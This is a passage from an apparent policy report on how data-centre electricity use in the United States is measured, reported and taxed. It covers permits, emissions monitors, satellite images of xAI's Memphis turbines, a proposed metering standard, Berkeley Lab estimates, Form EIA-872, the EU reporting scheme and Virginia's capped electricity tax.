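**Air permits.** Because burning fuel pollutes the air, most large generators need a permit from a state or local agency. The permit application usually lists each unit, so Thomas and his colleagues rely on these documents for their tracker. For the *New York Times* article *Why tech giants are ditching the power grid*, the Environmental Defense Fund used regulatory filings and manufacturers' data to estimate the pollution per unit of electricity from new gas plants in New Albany, Ohio. This kind of estimate doesn't require the plants to be running.

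A permit limits how much a plant may operate but doesn't record how much it actually does. It may also name a power developer instead of the company using the electricity. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reports that analysts had to piece together clues to identify Amazon as the customer for a 7.5 GW plant in Texas for its data centres.

These documents may become harder to find. In July 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting states decide whether to give public notice and 30 days for comments before approving certain permits for smaller sources of pollution. According to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026), the proposal could cover backup generators and gas equipment at data centres. It drew more than 4,200 comments, and the EPA had not finalised it by early October. PBS News' *EPA proposal could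 leave the public in the dark* (2026) warns that people could find it harder to learn about planned data centres. A tax authority could still demand the permits from the operator or the state, but the independent researchers who have found many of these plants first could not.

**Emissions monitors.** A continuous emissions monitor samples the exhaust in a chimney. Under the Acid Rain Program, a federal scheme to cut power plant pollution, operators of most large plants send EPA hourly data on emissions, fuel use and electrical output. For a regulator without access to the meters, these data are about the best public record of a generator's activity.

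EPA (2026) issued guidance in July that the program does not apply to "islanded" plants, which have no connection to a public grid. EPA reasoned that the program covers plants that sell electricity or must report to the Department of Energy as generating units, and that islanded plants do neither. The exemption therefore removes an hourly public record from sites that also have no revenue meter.

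The exemption applies to plants that an EPA official, quoted in *EPA says power for data centers can sidestep pollution laws* (McLaughlin, 2026), describes as "not connected in any way to the larger electricity grid". Some developers plan to use their gas plants only until a grid connection is ready, and EPA notes that a plant may come under the program once it connects. States can also require monitors in their own permits. But a monitor that records only carbon dioxide measures how much fuel the generators burn, not how much electricity they generate. Burning 1,000,000 MMBtu of gas releases about 53,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide whether the generators produce 95 GWh or 154 GWh.

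The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical office of the Department of Energy, collects an annual inventory of generators on Form EIA-860, which has a 1 MW threshold. A 3.3 MW gas engine is above it, but a row of 800 kW generators might not appear. Off-grid plants of any size may not appear either, if EPA is right that they have no duty to report to the Department of Energy. The inventory lists capacity, so even a complete entry does not show how much electricity a generator produced.

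**Images.** Satellite photographs can reveal a plant that nobody has announced. Images from August 2026 showed four finished blocks of gas engines at Novva's data centre in West Jordan, Utah. Thomas describes it as one of the country's largest operating on-site plants, yet it had received almost no media attention. Photographs can also show that a plant is behind schedule, for example if its foundations are still empty. Showing whether an engine is running takes a thermal camera, which captures only the moment when the image is taken and works less well on fuel cells and on engines inside buildings.

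### The xAI turbines near Memphis

The best-known test of these records is at xAI's Colossus data centres in the Memphis area. Since 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, has run dozens of gas turbines there, some without permits, and legal disputes over the turbines continue.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines at its first site. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned aerial photographs that showed 35. The city's mayor said only 15 were running. The group then published thermal images that showed 33 giving off substantial heat. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could operate for up to a year without a permit, so an authority that relied on the permit application would have missed more than half of them.

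The fleet has since grown. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that xAI had bought or leased dozens of mobile turbines, and that satellite images showed nearly 60 across its two sites, with foundations for many more. Their combined capacity was 1.5 GW, about three-quarters of the on-site capacity Cleanview had then found operating at American data centres.

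The images set an upper limit on how much electricity the site can generate. If 1.5 GW of turbines ran at full output all year, they would produce 13.1 TWh, and the operator would owe $131 million at the rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in Representative Salinas's bill. With the same allowance for spare generators, the steady load is between about 880 and 1,150 MW, and the tax would be $77 million to $101 million. Any power from the grid would be extra. A thermal survey could narrow the range, but a gas bill would narrow it much more, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how much of their capacity the turbines use.

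Annual records can easily miss mobile turbines. A company can rent a turbine in February, return it in October and have none to list in its year-end inventory. A turbine producing 25 MW throughout those eight months would generate about 146 GWh. The rental company's delivery records would show where the turbine had been, and a reporting rule could require rental companies to provide them.

### The dispute over states' permit lists

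Backup generators are the other large gap in measurement. They are usually diesel engines that start when the main supply fails, and most run for only a few dozen hours a year. If a 100 MW data centre ran its backup generators at full load for 50 hours, they would produce 5 GWh, about 0.6% of its annual electricity. They therefore matter little for a tax on energy, but more to grid planners, who want to know how much load could switch to its own supply in an emergency, and to a regulator who needs to know whether a site could operate without its declared power source.

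In February 2026 EIA tried to fill the gap with a supplement to its generator form, EIA-860S, which required air-permitting agencies in every state, the District of Columbia and five territories to list the generators they had permitted. EIA told the White House budget office that its existing inventory often left out backup generators or recorded them inconsistently, and might be missing several hundred to more than a thousand units. The budget office approved the form for six months, without public comment, a day after EIA asked for emergency clearance. In March EIA proposed to continue it for another three years.

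Attorneys general from ten states and the District of Columbia objected in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They argued that the law EIA relied on lets it demand information from "persons owning or operating facilities or business premises", and that a state is not such a person. They added that if the law did cover states, it might violate the constitutional rule that the federal government cannot order states to carry out federal programmes. EIA had said it chose the permitting agencies to avoid new reporting burdens on generator operators. The attorneys general said this moved the cost to the states.

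They also disputed EIA's estimate that each agency would need five hours. Agencies had spent from about 20 to more than 80 hours collecting only the data they could easily reach. Completing every field could take hundreds or thousands of hours per state, because the form requires details missing from many permits, such as capacity in megawatts and whether a generator synchronises with the grid. Air agencies are concerned with pollution, so their records may instead give an engine's horsepower or hourly fuel use.

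The attorneys general did not deny that the data would be useful. If EIA continued with the form, they wanted it to ask states only for the basic information needed to identify permit holders, and then send its questions to the operators. This seems better, because operators know their generators' capacity and running hours. The law that the attorneys general quote covers anyone engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption", which appears broad enough to include an off-grid data centre. However, permit lists would have missed the xAI turbines that had no permits.

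### A practical metering standard

A workable standard would start with an equipment register. The operator would file a site wiring diagram and list every generator and battery by serial number, including rented and backup units, with the dates they arrived and left. A low threshold of perhaps 100 kW per unit, combined with a total for the site, would keep operators from avoiding the rule by using many small engines.

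Each line into the data centre and each large generator would then have a sealed revenue-grade meter. Small engines would share one meter per block of about ten, to keep the number of meters manageable. Batteries would have two-way meters, and a sub-meter would measure the power plant's own consumption. An independent company would install, test and seal the meters, since no utility is there to do it. Backup generators that run only in emergencies could use an hour meter, which many of them already have. Multiplying the hours by the generator's rating gives an upper limit on its output.

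The meters would record energy every 15 minutes and send the readings directly to the authority or an independent data company, so the operator could not edit them first. Where there is no utility bill, the operator would also have to file its own return. Virginia's data-centre tax already has a filing rule for self-supplied electricity.

Every month the authority would make two comparisons. The readings on the lines into the data centre should match the site energy balance to within 1 or 2%, which allows for meter errors and losses in cables, transformers and batteries. The electricity generated should match the amount expected from the gas delivered, at the site's usual heat rate, to within about 5%. The supplier, not the operator, should provide the gas figures. Sites that burn diesel would report deliveries and the change in their tank levels.

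Inspectors would visit without notice to check seals, serial numbers and cables against the register. They could use satellite photographs to decide where to go, for example when an image shows 12 turbines but the register lists 10. At sites with turbines, they should also check the fuel lines, because an undeclared generator still needs gas.

The standard also needs a rule for missing data, or an operator could save money by letting a meter fail. The authority could assume that a generator ran at full capacity for every interval without a reading, unless the fuel records proved otherwise. A day without readings from a 38 MW turbine would then count as 912 MWh.

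## Who must report data-centre electricity use, and how good are the totals?

No federal rule in the United States yet requires data centres to report how much electricity they use, so metering every site would not by itself produce a national total. EIA (2025) describes ten electric power surveys, which go to the companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity. Utilities have traditionally grouped their sales into broad customer classes, such as residential, commercial and industrial, so a data centre's consumption is counted with that of offices or factories. Published totals for data centres have therefore been estimates, mostly based on how many machines manufacturers sell.

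### How Berkeley Lab builds its estimate

The best-known American figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity. The Congressional Research Service repeats this estimate. Representative Salinas's revenue forecast for her tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour also implies 176 TWh, so it seems to rest on the same old, modelled figure.

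In June 2026 Smith and colleagues updated the laboratory's model. Their method is "bottom-up", which means that they start with individual machines and add up their consumption:

1. Add up the servers shipped over several years and remove those that have reached the end of their working life. The rest are the *installed base*.
2. Estimate each type of server's average power from its rating, its draw when idle and how hard it works.
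3. Add storage and network equipment.
4. Add cooling and other overhead, using simulations of cooling systems and data on the types and locations of buildings.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

annual electricity = machines in service × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Suppose manufacturers ship 100,000 AI servers a year and each lasts five years, so 500,000 are in service. Each server draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle, and works 60% of the time, for an average of 5.6 kW. Together they draw 2.8 GW, or 24.5 TWh over a year, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 29.4 TWh. With the same shipments, the total would be 34.2 TWh if idle power were 3 kW and the servers worked 70% of the time. It would be 23.5 TWh if the servers lasted four years and the other original assumptions held.

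Smith and colleagues tested their own assumptions in a similar way. Their reference case is 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of American electricity use.

| Scenario | Electricity use in 2030 | Change from reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | |
| Fewer installations of IT equipment | 578 TWh | −11% |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 TWh | −9% |
| More graphics chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2% |
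| Higher idle power and utilisation of AI servers | 782 TWh | +20% |
| Low combination | 521 TWh | −20% |
| High combination | 843 TWh | +30% |

Multiplying the two upward adjustments gives about 800 TWh. The high combination is larger because the researchers also allowed for uncertainty that the single adjustments leave out. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the difference between the low and high combinations is worth $3.2 billion a year.

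By 2030 everyone will know how many chips manufacturers shipped, which will remove some of this uncertainty. But the largest adjustment concerns how AI servers behave once they are running, and settling that requires readings from working data centres rather than better sales data.

The inputs are also hard for outsiders to check. Smith and colleagues obtained them from three market-research companies, Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation (IDC), and consulted experts at equipment manufacturers and data-centre operators. Models based on sales can also overstate electricity use, because they count servers that are still waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection unless the researchers correct for the delay.

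The laboratory's previous report, published in December 2024, projected that data centres' energy use would double or triple by 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024). It projected that they would use 6.7 to 12.0% of American electricity in 2028, while the new range for 2030 is 9.5 to 15.3%. The two ranges are compatible, but that is weak evidence for either, because both come from the same laboratory and nobody has a measured total to compare them with.

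### A sixfold spread for 2020

Researchers disagree even more about 2020, for which published estimates of global data-centre electricity use range from 196 to 1,200 TWh.

Much of the spread between estimates comes from differences in method. Some researchers scale up an old figure for energy use in line with internet traffic or computing work, which ignores improvements in efficiency. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the work done by data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, because servers improved and work moved to larger, more efficient sites. Scaling up the 194 TWh with the work would have given about 1,260 TWh for 2018, about six times the paper's estimate. Estimates for 2020 also differ because some are forecasts made years earlier.

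Totals also differ because researchers disagree about what to count. Berkeley Lab's estimate of 176 TWh for the United States in 2023 leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which EIA provisionally put at 0.6 to 2.3% of American electricity use, according to Utility Dive. That would be roughly 24 to 92 TWh in 2023, so counting mining as data-centre work would raise the total to between 200 and 268 TWh. Researchers must also decide whether to count small server rooms in office buildings and the telecommunications networks between data centres.

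In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine (2022) traced 258 published estimates to their 676 sources. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and 11% had broken web links. Many of the estimates relied on private data from IDC or from the network equipment maker Cisco. Estimates that appear to confirm one another may therefore rely on the same private data, which readers cannot check.

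The top of the range, 1,200 TWh, is very unlikely to be right. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, well under half as much, even after several years of rapid growth in AI. But the IEA's figure also comes from a model based on server shipments, so the comparison shows only that the highest estimate is out of line with the best current method.

### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

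EIA (2026) began surveying data-centre companies directly in March, with three pilot surveys. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, and asked each to report on at least one site. Companies in the two states received a web form, and EIA staff interviewed those in the Virginia and DC area in person.

In a letter to Senator Warren that April, EIA (2026) said its questions covered subjects including annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, floor area, PUE, servers and cooling. Each site received only some of the questions. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by the end of September. It wanted to find out which questions companies could answer well. Nobody could calculate a national total from the replies, because participation was voluntary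 and a company with dozens of data centres could report on just one.

Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA proposed the permanent survey in a *Federal Register* notice on 27 November. Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would collect annual figures from each data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA will take comments until 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026, which should produce the first measured national total.

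The threshold applies to the power the IT equipment could draw, so a site with a PUE of 1.4 would qualify when its total capacity reached 1.4 MW. The threshold should exclude little of the electricity that data centres use. A thousand server rooms, each with 500 kW of IT equipment running at full load and the same PUE, would use about 6 TWh a year, or 3 to 4% of Berkeley Lab's total for 2023.

EIA's definition of a facility also includes a clearly separated part of a building, together with its backup power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling must also report, so an operator cannot avoid the survey by describing each hall as a separate small data centre.

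EIA did not list its questions in the notice, writing only that it would collect "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". It is therefore not settled how the survey will treat on-site generation, although the pilots covered it. EIA should ask for gross consumption, grid purchases and on-site generation separately. If it asked only about purchases, the survey would miss all self-supplied electricity.

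The notice also leaves open whether companies will have to respond. EIA told Senator Warren in April that it was planning a mandatory survey, which she and Senator Josh Hawley had urged it to adopt. The letter from Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets EIA demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". If the survey were voluntary, EIA would have to guess the consumption of companies that did not reply, which might include some of the largest.

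The cost of responding should not be much of an obstacle. EIA expects 1,400 responses to take a total of 12,200 hours, or just under nine hours and about $830 each. A 100 MW data centre that pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour spends that much on electricity every ten minutes. EIA's estimate may be too low, since state agencies told EIA that its survey of generator permits took them far longer than it had predicted, but even ten times the cost would be trivial for a large operator.

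### Utility sales and a register of large loads

Congress has approved a second source of data through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill mainly intended to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Congress gave final approval on 1 December (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*), and the bill then went to President Trump (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*).

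Under the bill, utilities would report the electricity they sell to data centres separately from their other sales. 商傳媒 says EIA would have to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its annual survey of utilities' sales and revenue. The bill also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the bill, expects data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

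Utilities' figures have the advantage of coming from revenue meters, and the company that reports them is not the one using the electricity. They also cover data centres below EIA-872's threshold, if the utility knows what its customer does. A property company's account might be for a data centre or a warehouse, so EIA will need to tell utilities how to classify such accounts.

The sales data on Form EIA-861 would miss electricity generated on site. On-site plants already operating could supply roughly 25 to 33 TWh a year to American data centres. EIA could roughly estimate the national total of self-supplied electricity by subtracting utilities' sales to data centres from the consumption that operators report on Form EIA-872. Both forms would need the same definition of a data centre, and EIA would have to allow for sites below 1 MW and for power that companies buy from suppliers other than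 their local utility.

In July 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large customers. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, PJM could have cut these customers' power during shortages. In October FERC rejected most of the plan for such cuts. But it has approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the continent's grids, has asked FERC to approve standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more.

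A registry of this kind shows where the largest sites are and how much power they could draw, which a grid operator needs to know in an emergency. It is less useful for estimating total electricity use. Ten 49 MW sites would not appear in it, although together they could use over 4 TWh a year, and a 50 MW entry does not show whether the customer draws an average of 20 MW or 50 MW.

Senator Warner of Virginia (2026) drafted a bill that would require data-centre operators to report their electricity and water use. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, would have operators report to the states where their data centres are. State reporting would suit local planning, but it could make the national total worse if each state used its own definitions.

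### The European Union's scheme

The European Union already requires data centres by law to report their electricity use, while the United States is still debating such a requirement. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half the threshold of Form EIA-872. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Owners and operators send their figures to a European database, directly or through a national scheme. They first reported in September 2024, and the deadline has since been 15 May each year.

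A 2024 Commission regulation requires them to report the site's total energy consumption and the part that IT equipment uses, from which the database calculates the site's PUE. They must also report installed IT power, floor area, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. They report renewable energy generated on site separately from renewable certificates and purchase contracts.

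Only about a third of the data centres required to report in the first round did so. The directive leaves enforcement to national governments, and some were slow to write the requirement into their own law. Adding up the reported figures understates consumption because most sites are missing, but tripling the sum would overstate it if the large operators reported and the small ones did not.

The Commission publishes totals and averages for the whole Union and for each country. It keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential, so residents cannot look up a local site's electricity use in the database.

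| Scheme | Who reports | Which sites | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Operators | 1 MW or more of IT capacity | Smaller sites, and non-respondents if voluntary |
| Revised Form EIA-861 (in BAAJA) | Utilities | Utilities' data-centre customers | On-site and off-grid generation |
| Large-load registry | Utilities | 50 MW or more | Smaller sites, actual consumption over the year |
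| European database | Owners and operators | 500 kW or more of IT power | Smaller sites, defence sites, operators that do not comply |

### Confidential totals or public sites

EIA also plans to publish only aggregate results from Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would collect the data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which restricts information collected under a promise of confidentiality to statistical uses. EIA therefore could not pass a company's return to a tax office or to a regulator checking compliance. Either would need its own reporting law.

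Even aggregates can reveal how much electricity individual sites use. If a state has only two large operators, each can subtract its own consumption from the state total to find the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold such figures, so the survey may show little about states with few data centres. The revised Form EIA-861 could instead reveal too much, because EIA publishes sales for each utility and a rural electricity cooperative may serve a single data centre. The cooperative's new entry would then be that site's grid consumption, unless EIA withheld it.

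Companies generally treat details of their energy use as proprietary, according to *Wired* reporting cited by the Institute for Energy Research, a group that promotes free markets in energy. Their secrecy is understandable, because a competitor who knows a site's consumption and chip type can estimate how much computing its owner has and how fast it is expanding, just as Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 GW into a number of chips. With monthly figures, a competitor could even tell when a large training run began.

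In early 2024, EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorisation. The Texas Blockchain Council sued, objecting that EIA had skipped the full review and that some questions sought proprietary data. Utility Dive reports that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. EIA has been more cautious with data centres, running voluntary pilots, inviting public comment and promising confidentiality. This has taken longer but should make the survey harder to challenge.

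In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to provide or pay for the new generation their data centres need. Senator Warren's office (2026) argues that neither Congress nor the public has the data to hold them to it. A national total would not help much, because it would not show which companies had kept their promise. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a broader case for transparency about data centres.

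Publishing figures for each site would also make them more accurate, because people outside EIA could then find mistakes. Researchers could compare a reported 300 GWh with the site's air permit, satellite photographs and the size of its substation, and local officials could compare it with what the developer had told them.

The commercial objection to publishing electricity use is strong for recent, detailed readings but much weaker for annual totals. Satellite images and permits already show roughly how large most big sites are, and some developers announce their own capacity. Publishing each large site's annual consumption a year or two late, while keeping hourly data confidential, would give residents and researchers most of what they need. Competitors would learn little by then, since the operator might have doubled its capacity or replaced its chips.

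### AI and the companies behind the load

Neither the European scheme nor the planned utility reports distinguish AI from other computing. Form EIA-872 might do better, because EIA asked about servers in its pilots. If EIA asks in the final form what share of a site's IT capacity is accelerators, it could at least publish a total for data centres built mostly for AI.

Warner's bill shows how lawmakers may be forced to distinguish AI data centres from others. Its reporting duty covers data-centre operators in general, but it would deny "AI data centers" a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment early. Companies will dispute that label when money depends on it. Reports of electricity use alone would not settle whether the label applies, but a count of accelerators would help a lot.

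It is also hard to tell from the schemes' data which company controls the computing. EIA wants operators to file the reports, and the European database records each site's owner and operator, so most of the electricity used by the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rent would appear in other companies' reports.

EIA could address this by adding one question that asks operators to name any customer using more than, say, 10 MW of a site's IT load and to give that customer's yearly energy use. Cloud companies would have to report the combined use of customers spread across many sites, since a developer might use 8 MW at each of twenty data centres without reaching the threshold at any of them. EIA could then add up each developer's use across the country, but under the 2018 law it could not publish the totals by name.

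## What does Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity show?

Since 1 July 2026 Virginia has charged data centres 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. The tax lasts until 30 June 2028 unless lawmakers renew it. It is the first such statewide tax in the United States, and it applies in the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Some European governments have instead raised data centres' electricity taxes by ending reduced rates. Sweden and Norway have done this, and Finland planned to do the same in July 2026, according to Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*.

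The tax came out of a budget dispute over a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which Virginia's Senate wanted to repeal and House leaders wanted to keep. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that the Senate's finance committee then suggested a fee on data centres' diesel generators, tied to their capacity. According to Virginia Business, the fee would have raised $1.7 billion over two years. On 22 June lawmakers passed the electricity tax instead and kept the exemption, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). They expect the tax to raise $600 million a year.

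### Who owes the tax, and on which electricity

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) defines a data centre as a facility whose primary services are the centralised storage, management and processing of digital data. The facility must also house certain systems, including equipment that handles at least 1 MW of power and cooling capacity. An office tower with a large server room is therefore probably exempt, because storing and processing data is not its main purpose.

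The 1 MW test counts more than IT load. A site with 800 kW of IT equipment and a PUE of 1.4 needs 1.12 MW in total, so it would probably owe Virginia's tax, although it would fall below the threshold of the proposed federal survey, Form EIA-872. The test is based on capacity, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by using less electricity. A site above the threshold pays tax on every kilowatt-hour, so one that runs steadily at 1 MW owes about $96,000 a year, while one with equipment for only 0.9 MW owes nothing.

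A facility is also exempt if its primary function is to help provide internet access or communication services. Jarvis says the definition was written to exclude telecommunications companies, but the exemption depends on what the building does, not who owns it, so a telephone company would owe the tax on a cloud data centre it opened. Disputes are most likely over buildings where networks interconnect and the owner also rents out space for servers.

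The tax falls on all electricity consumed at the site, whether it comes from a utility, a cooperative, a competitive supplier or the operator's own generators. Self-supplied electricity means either power generated at the data centre for its own use, or power generated elsewhere for the data centre if the owner can lawfully deliver it without a utility or licensed supplier. Electricity delivered over a private line from a neighbouring plant would therefore still be taxed.

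The 100 MW data centre that gets 60 MW from the grid and 40 MW from its own turbines owes $9.64 million in tax over a year of steady running. Of that, $5.78 million is for the grid power and $3.85 million is for the power it generates.

Anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data centre counts as its operator, so a landlord, a management company and several tenants might all qualify at one site. Among them, whoever is responsible for paying the utility account owes the tax on electricity delivered through it, and whoever is responsible for any self-supplied generation owes the tax on that electricity. An outside power company that owns only the turbines is not an operator under this definition, so the data-centre company that arranged the supply presumably remains liable.

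This rule makes the tax easy to collect, but the tax records identify the account holder rather than the company that controls the computing. In the colocation building described earlier, which used 30,000 MWh in a month, the landlord would owe $330,000. The tax authority would not need to know that tenant A accounted for $198,000 of it.

### Bills, returns and cross-checks

For supplied electricity, the supplier lists the tax as a separate line on the data centre's invoice, collects it and passes it to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities. The Commission already collected an older tax on electricity consumption, and lawmakers applied that tax's rules on audits, interest, penalties and appeals to the new one. According to Haner's *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, the older tax has existed for about 25 years. It charges large users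 about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour, and only on power from a utility. A large data centre on the grid now pays both taxes, which total nearly 1.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 13 times the rate for other large users.

The supplier still has to know which of its customers are data centres, and the law does not itself create a register of operators. The law gave the Commission 60 days to issue guidelines and leaves any further rules to it.

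An operator that supplies its own electricity must file with two agencies. By the end of each month, it sends the Commission a return and the tax for the previous month, in the form the Commission prescribes. Each quarter it also reports its usage to the Department of Environmental Quality, which must verify the figures with the Commission. If an operator's returns for October, November and December show 20, 21 and 19 GWh, its quarterly report should show 60 GWh.

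That comparison would catch an operator that gave the two agencies different numbers, but not one that gave both the same wrong number, since both filings come from the operator. The environmental department also issues air permits, so it knows which generators it has allowed at a site and could check whether the reported electricity is plausible for those machines. The law does not require sealed meters on generators or mention fuel records, which would be a more independent check.

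It also doesn't specify where to measure. Suppose a 100 MW site generates all its own power, and the power plant's pumps and fans use roughly another 3%, or about 26 GWh a year. Counting that as electricity consumed at the data centre would add about $290,000 a year to the tax.

The law has no exception for emergency generators, so on a plain reading their output is taxable when it powers the data centre. The amounts are small. Running a 100 MW site on diesel for 50 hours would cost $55,000 in tax, and during an outage most of that would replace tax the operator would have paid on grid power.

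### What an operator pays once refunds begin

The rate equals $11 per megawatt-hour. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year and owes about $9.6 million in tax. Donnellan's example site has a maximum load of 100 MW but averages 90% of that, so it owes $8.7 million.

The state can keep no more than $600 million in a fiscal year, which runs from July to June. Collections reach that amount when data centres have used

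$600 million ÷ $11 per MWh = 54.5 million MWh, or 54.5 TWh,

which is an average draw of 6.23 GW. Anything above $600 million goes into a separate fund. The Commission takes its administrative costs from the excess and refunds the rest in the next fiscal year, in proportion to what each operator paid. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* gives the example of a year in which the tax raises $650 million. The state refunds $50 million, and a data centre that paid 1% of the tax gets $500,000.

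The refund changes what kind of tax this is. If *e* is one operator's electricity and *E* is the total for all operators, the operator first pays $11 × *e*. Its refund is its share, *e* ÷ *E*, of the excess, which is $11 × *E* minus $600 million. Subtracting the refund from the payment cancels the $11 rate and leaves

net tax = $600 million × *e* ÷ *E*

before administrative costs. Above the cap, then, Virginia divides a fixed sum among operators according to their shares of the electricity.

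| Taxed electricity | Collected | Refunded | Effective rate per kWh | Net tax on a steady 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh | $440 million | None | 1.10 cents | $9.6 million |
| 54.5 TWh | $600 million | None | 1.10 cents | $9.6 million |
| 70 TWh | $770 million | $170 million | 0.86 cents | $7.5 million |
| 100 TWh | $1,100 million | $500 million | 0.60 cents | $5.3 million |

The effective rate falls as the industry grows, which is the opposite of what a government would want if it were taxing the industry's total burden. If the industry used 70 TWh and every operator then cut its use by 10%, they would still pay $600 million in total.

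A single operator does save by using less, though not the full 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a company uses 14 of the 70 TWh and so pays $120 million. If it cuts its use to 13 TWh and nobody else changes, it pays $113 million. It saves about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour cut, and its competitors pay the $7 million. A small operator would save close to the full effective rate of 0.86 cents, because its cut would hardly change total electricity use.

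Operators pay the full 1.1 cents during the year and wait until the next fiscal year for the refund, which comes without interest. The 100 MW site in the 70 TWh case would in effect have lent the state about $2.1 million. The refund for supplied electricity goes to the holder of the utility account, so a tenant that has reimbursed its landlord for the tax needs a lease clause to get its share back.

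### The first collections

The first payment, in September 2026, was supposed to cover July and August. It brought in about $25 million (Kutner (2026), *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). On 20 October, the Commission told the Senate's budget committee that those two months should have produced about $100 million, but that actual collections were about $26 million (Scott (2026), *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

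At 1.1 cents per kWh, $26 million in tax corresponds to 2.4 TWh, or an average draw of 1.6 GW. OpenAI alone had more computing capacity than that at the end of 2025, so this is very unlikely to be all the electricity used in the hemisphere's largest data-centre market. Late payments, or suppliers that had not yet identified all their data-centre customers, are more likely explanations than low consumption.

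October's figures support this. *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that the tax raised $66.5 million that month and $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year. Whether revenue is ahead of or behind the state's forecast depends on which months' electricity those payments covered. If all of October's revenue was tax on September's electricity, data centres drew an average of 8.4 GW in September, and a full year at that pace would raise about $800 million, well above the cap. If October's revenue also included late payments for July and August, the tax raised $91.4 million for three months' use, compared with the $150 million implied by the forecast. The totals do not separate late payments from current ones.

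The state still projects $600 million by 30 June 2027. It needs another $509 million over eight months, or about $64 million a month, slightly less than it received in October. If the tax on June's electricity arrives in July, the first fiscal year would include only eleven months of consumption, and data centres would have to use electricity at a rate of about 59.5 TWh a year for the state to reach the cap.

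Lawmakers can revise the tax in their 2027 session. A legislative subcommittee is studying the equipment exemption and other ways to raise revenue from data centres, with recommendations due by 15 December 2026. The agenda that Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democratic leaders announced in November focuses on other matters, including proposals to require local approval for sites using more than 25 MW, ban nondisclosure agreements with local officials and tighten oversight of cooling water (Schmidt and Heckt, 2026, *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027*).

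### Solar, coal and climate damage

Haner mainly objects that the tax treats a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel the same as one from coal. A data centre that builds its own solar farm pays as much as one that runs on diesel, whereas a household pays no consumption tax on power from its own rooftop solar panels. The tax therefore gives operators no reason to choose cleaner generation.

Haner adds that the refund makes this worse, because data centres that use renewable power reduce the tax on those that use fossil fuels. This is true when collections exceed the cap. If new solar-powered sites raised taxed consumption from 70 to 80 TWh, everyone's effective rate would fall from 0.86 to 0.75 cents. But new gas-powered sites would have the same effect, so the problem is the fixed sum rather than solar power.

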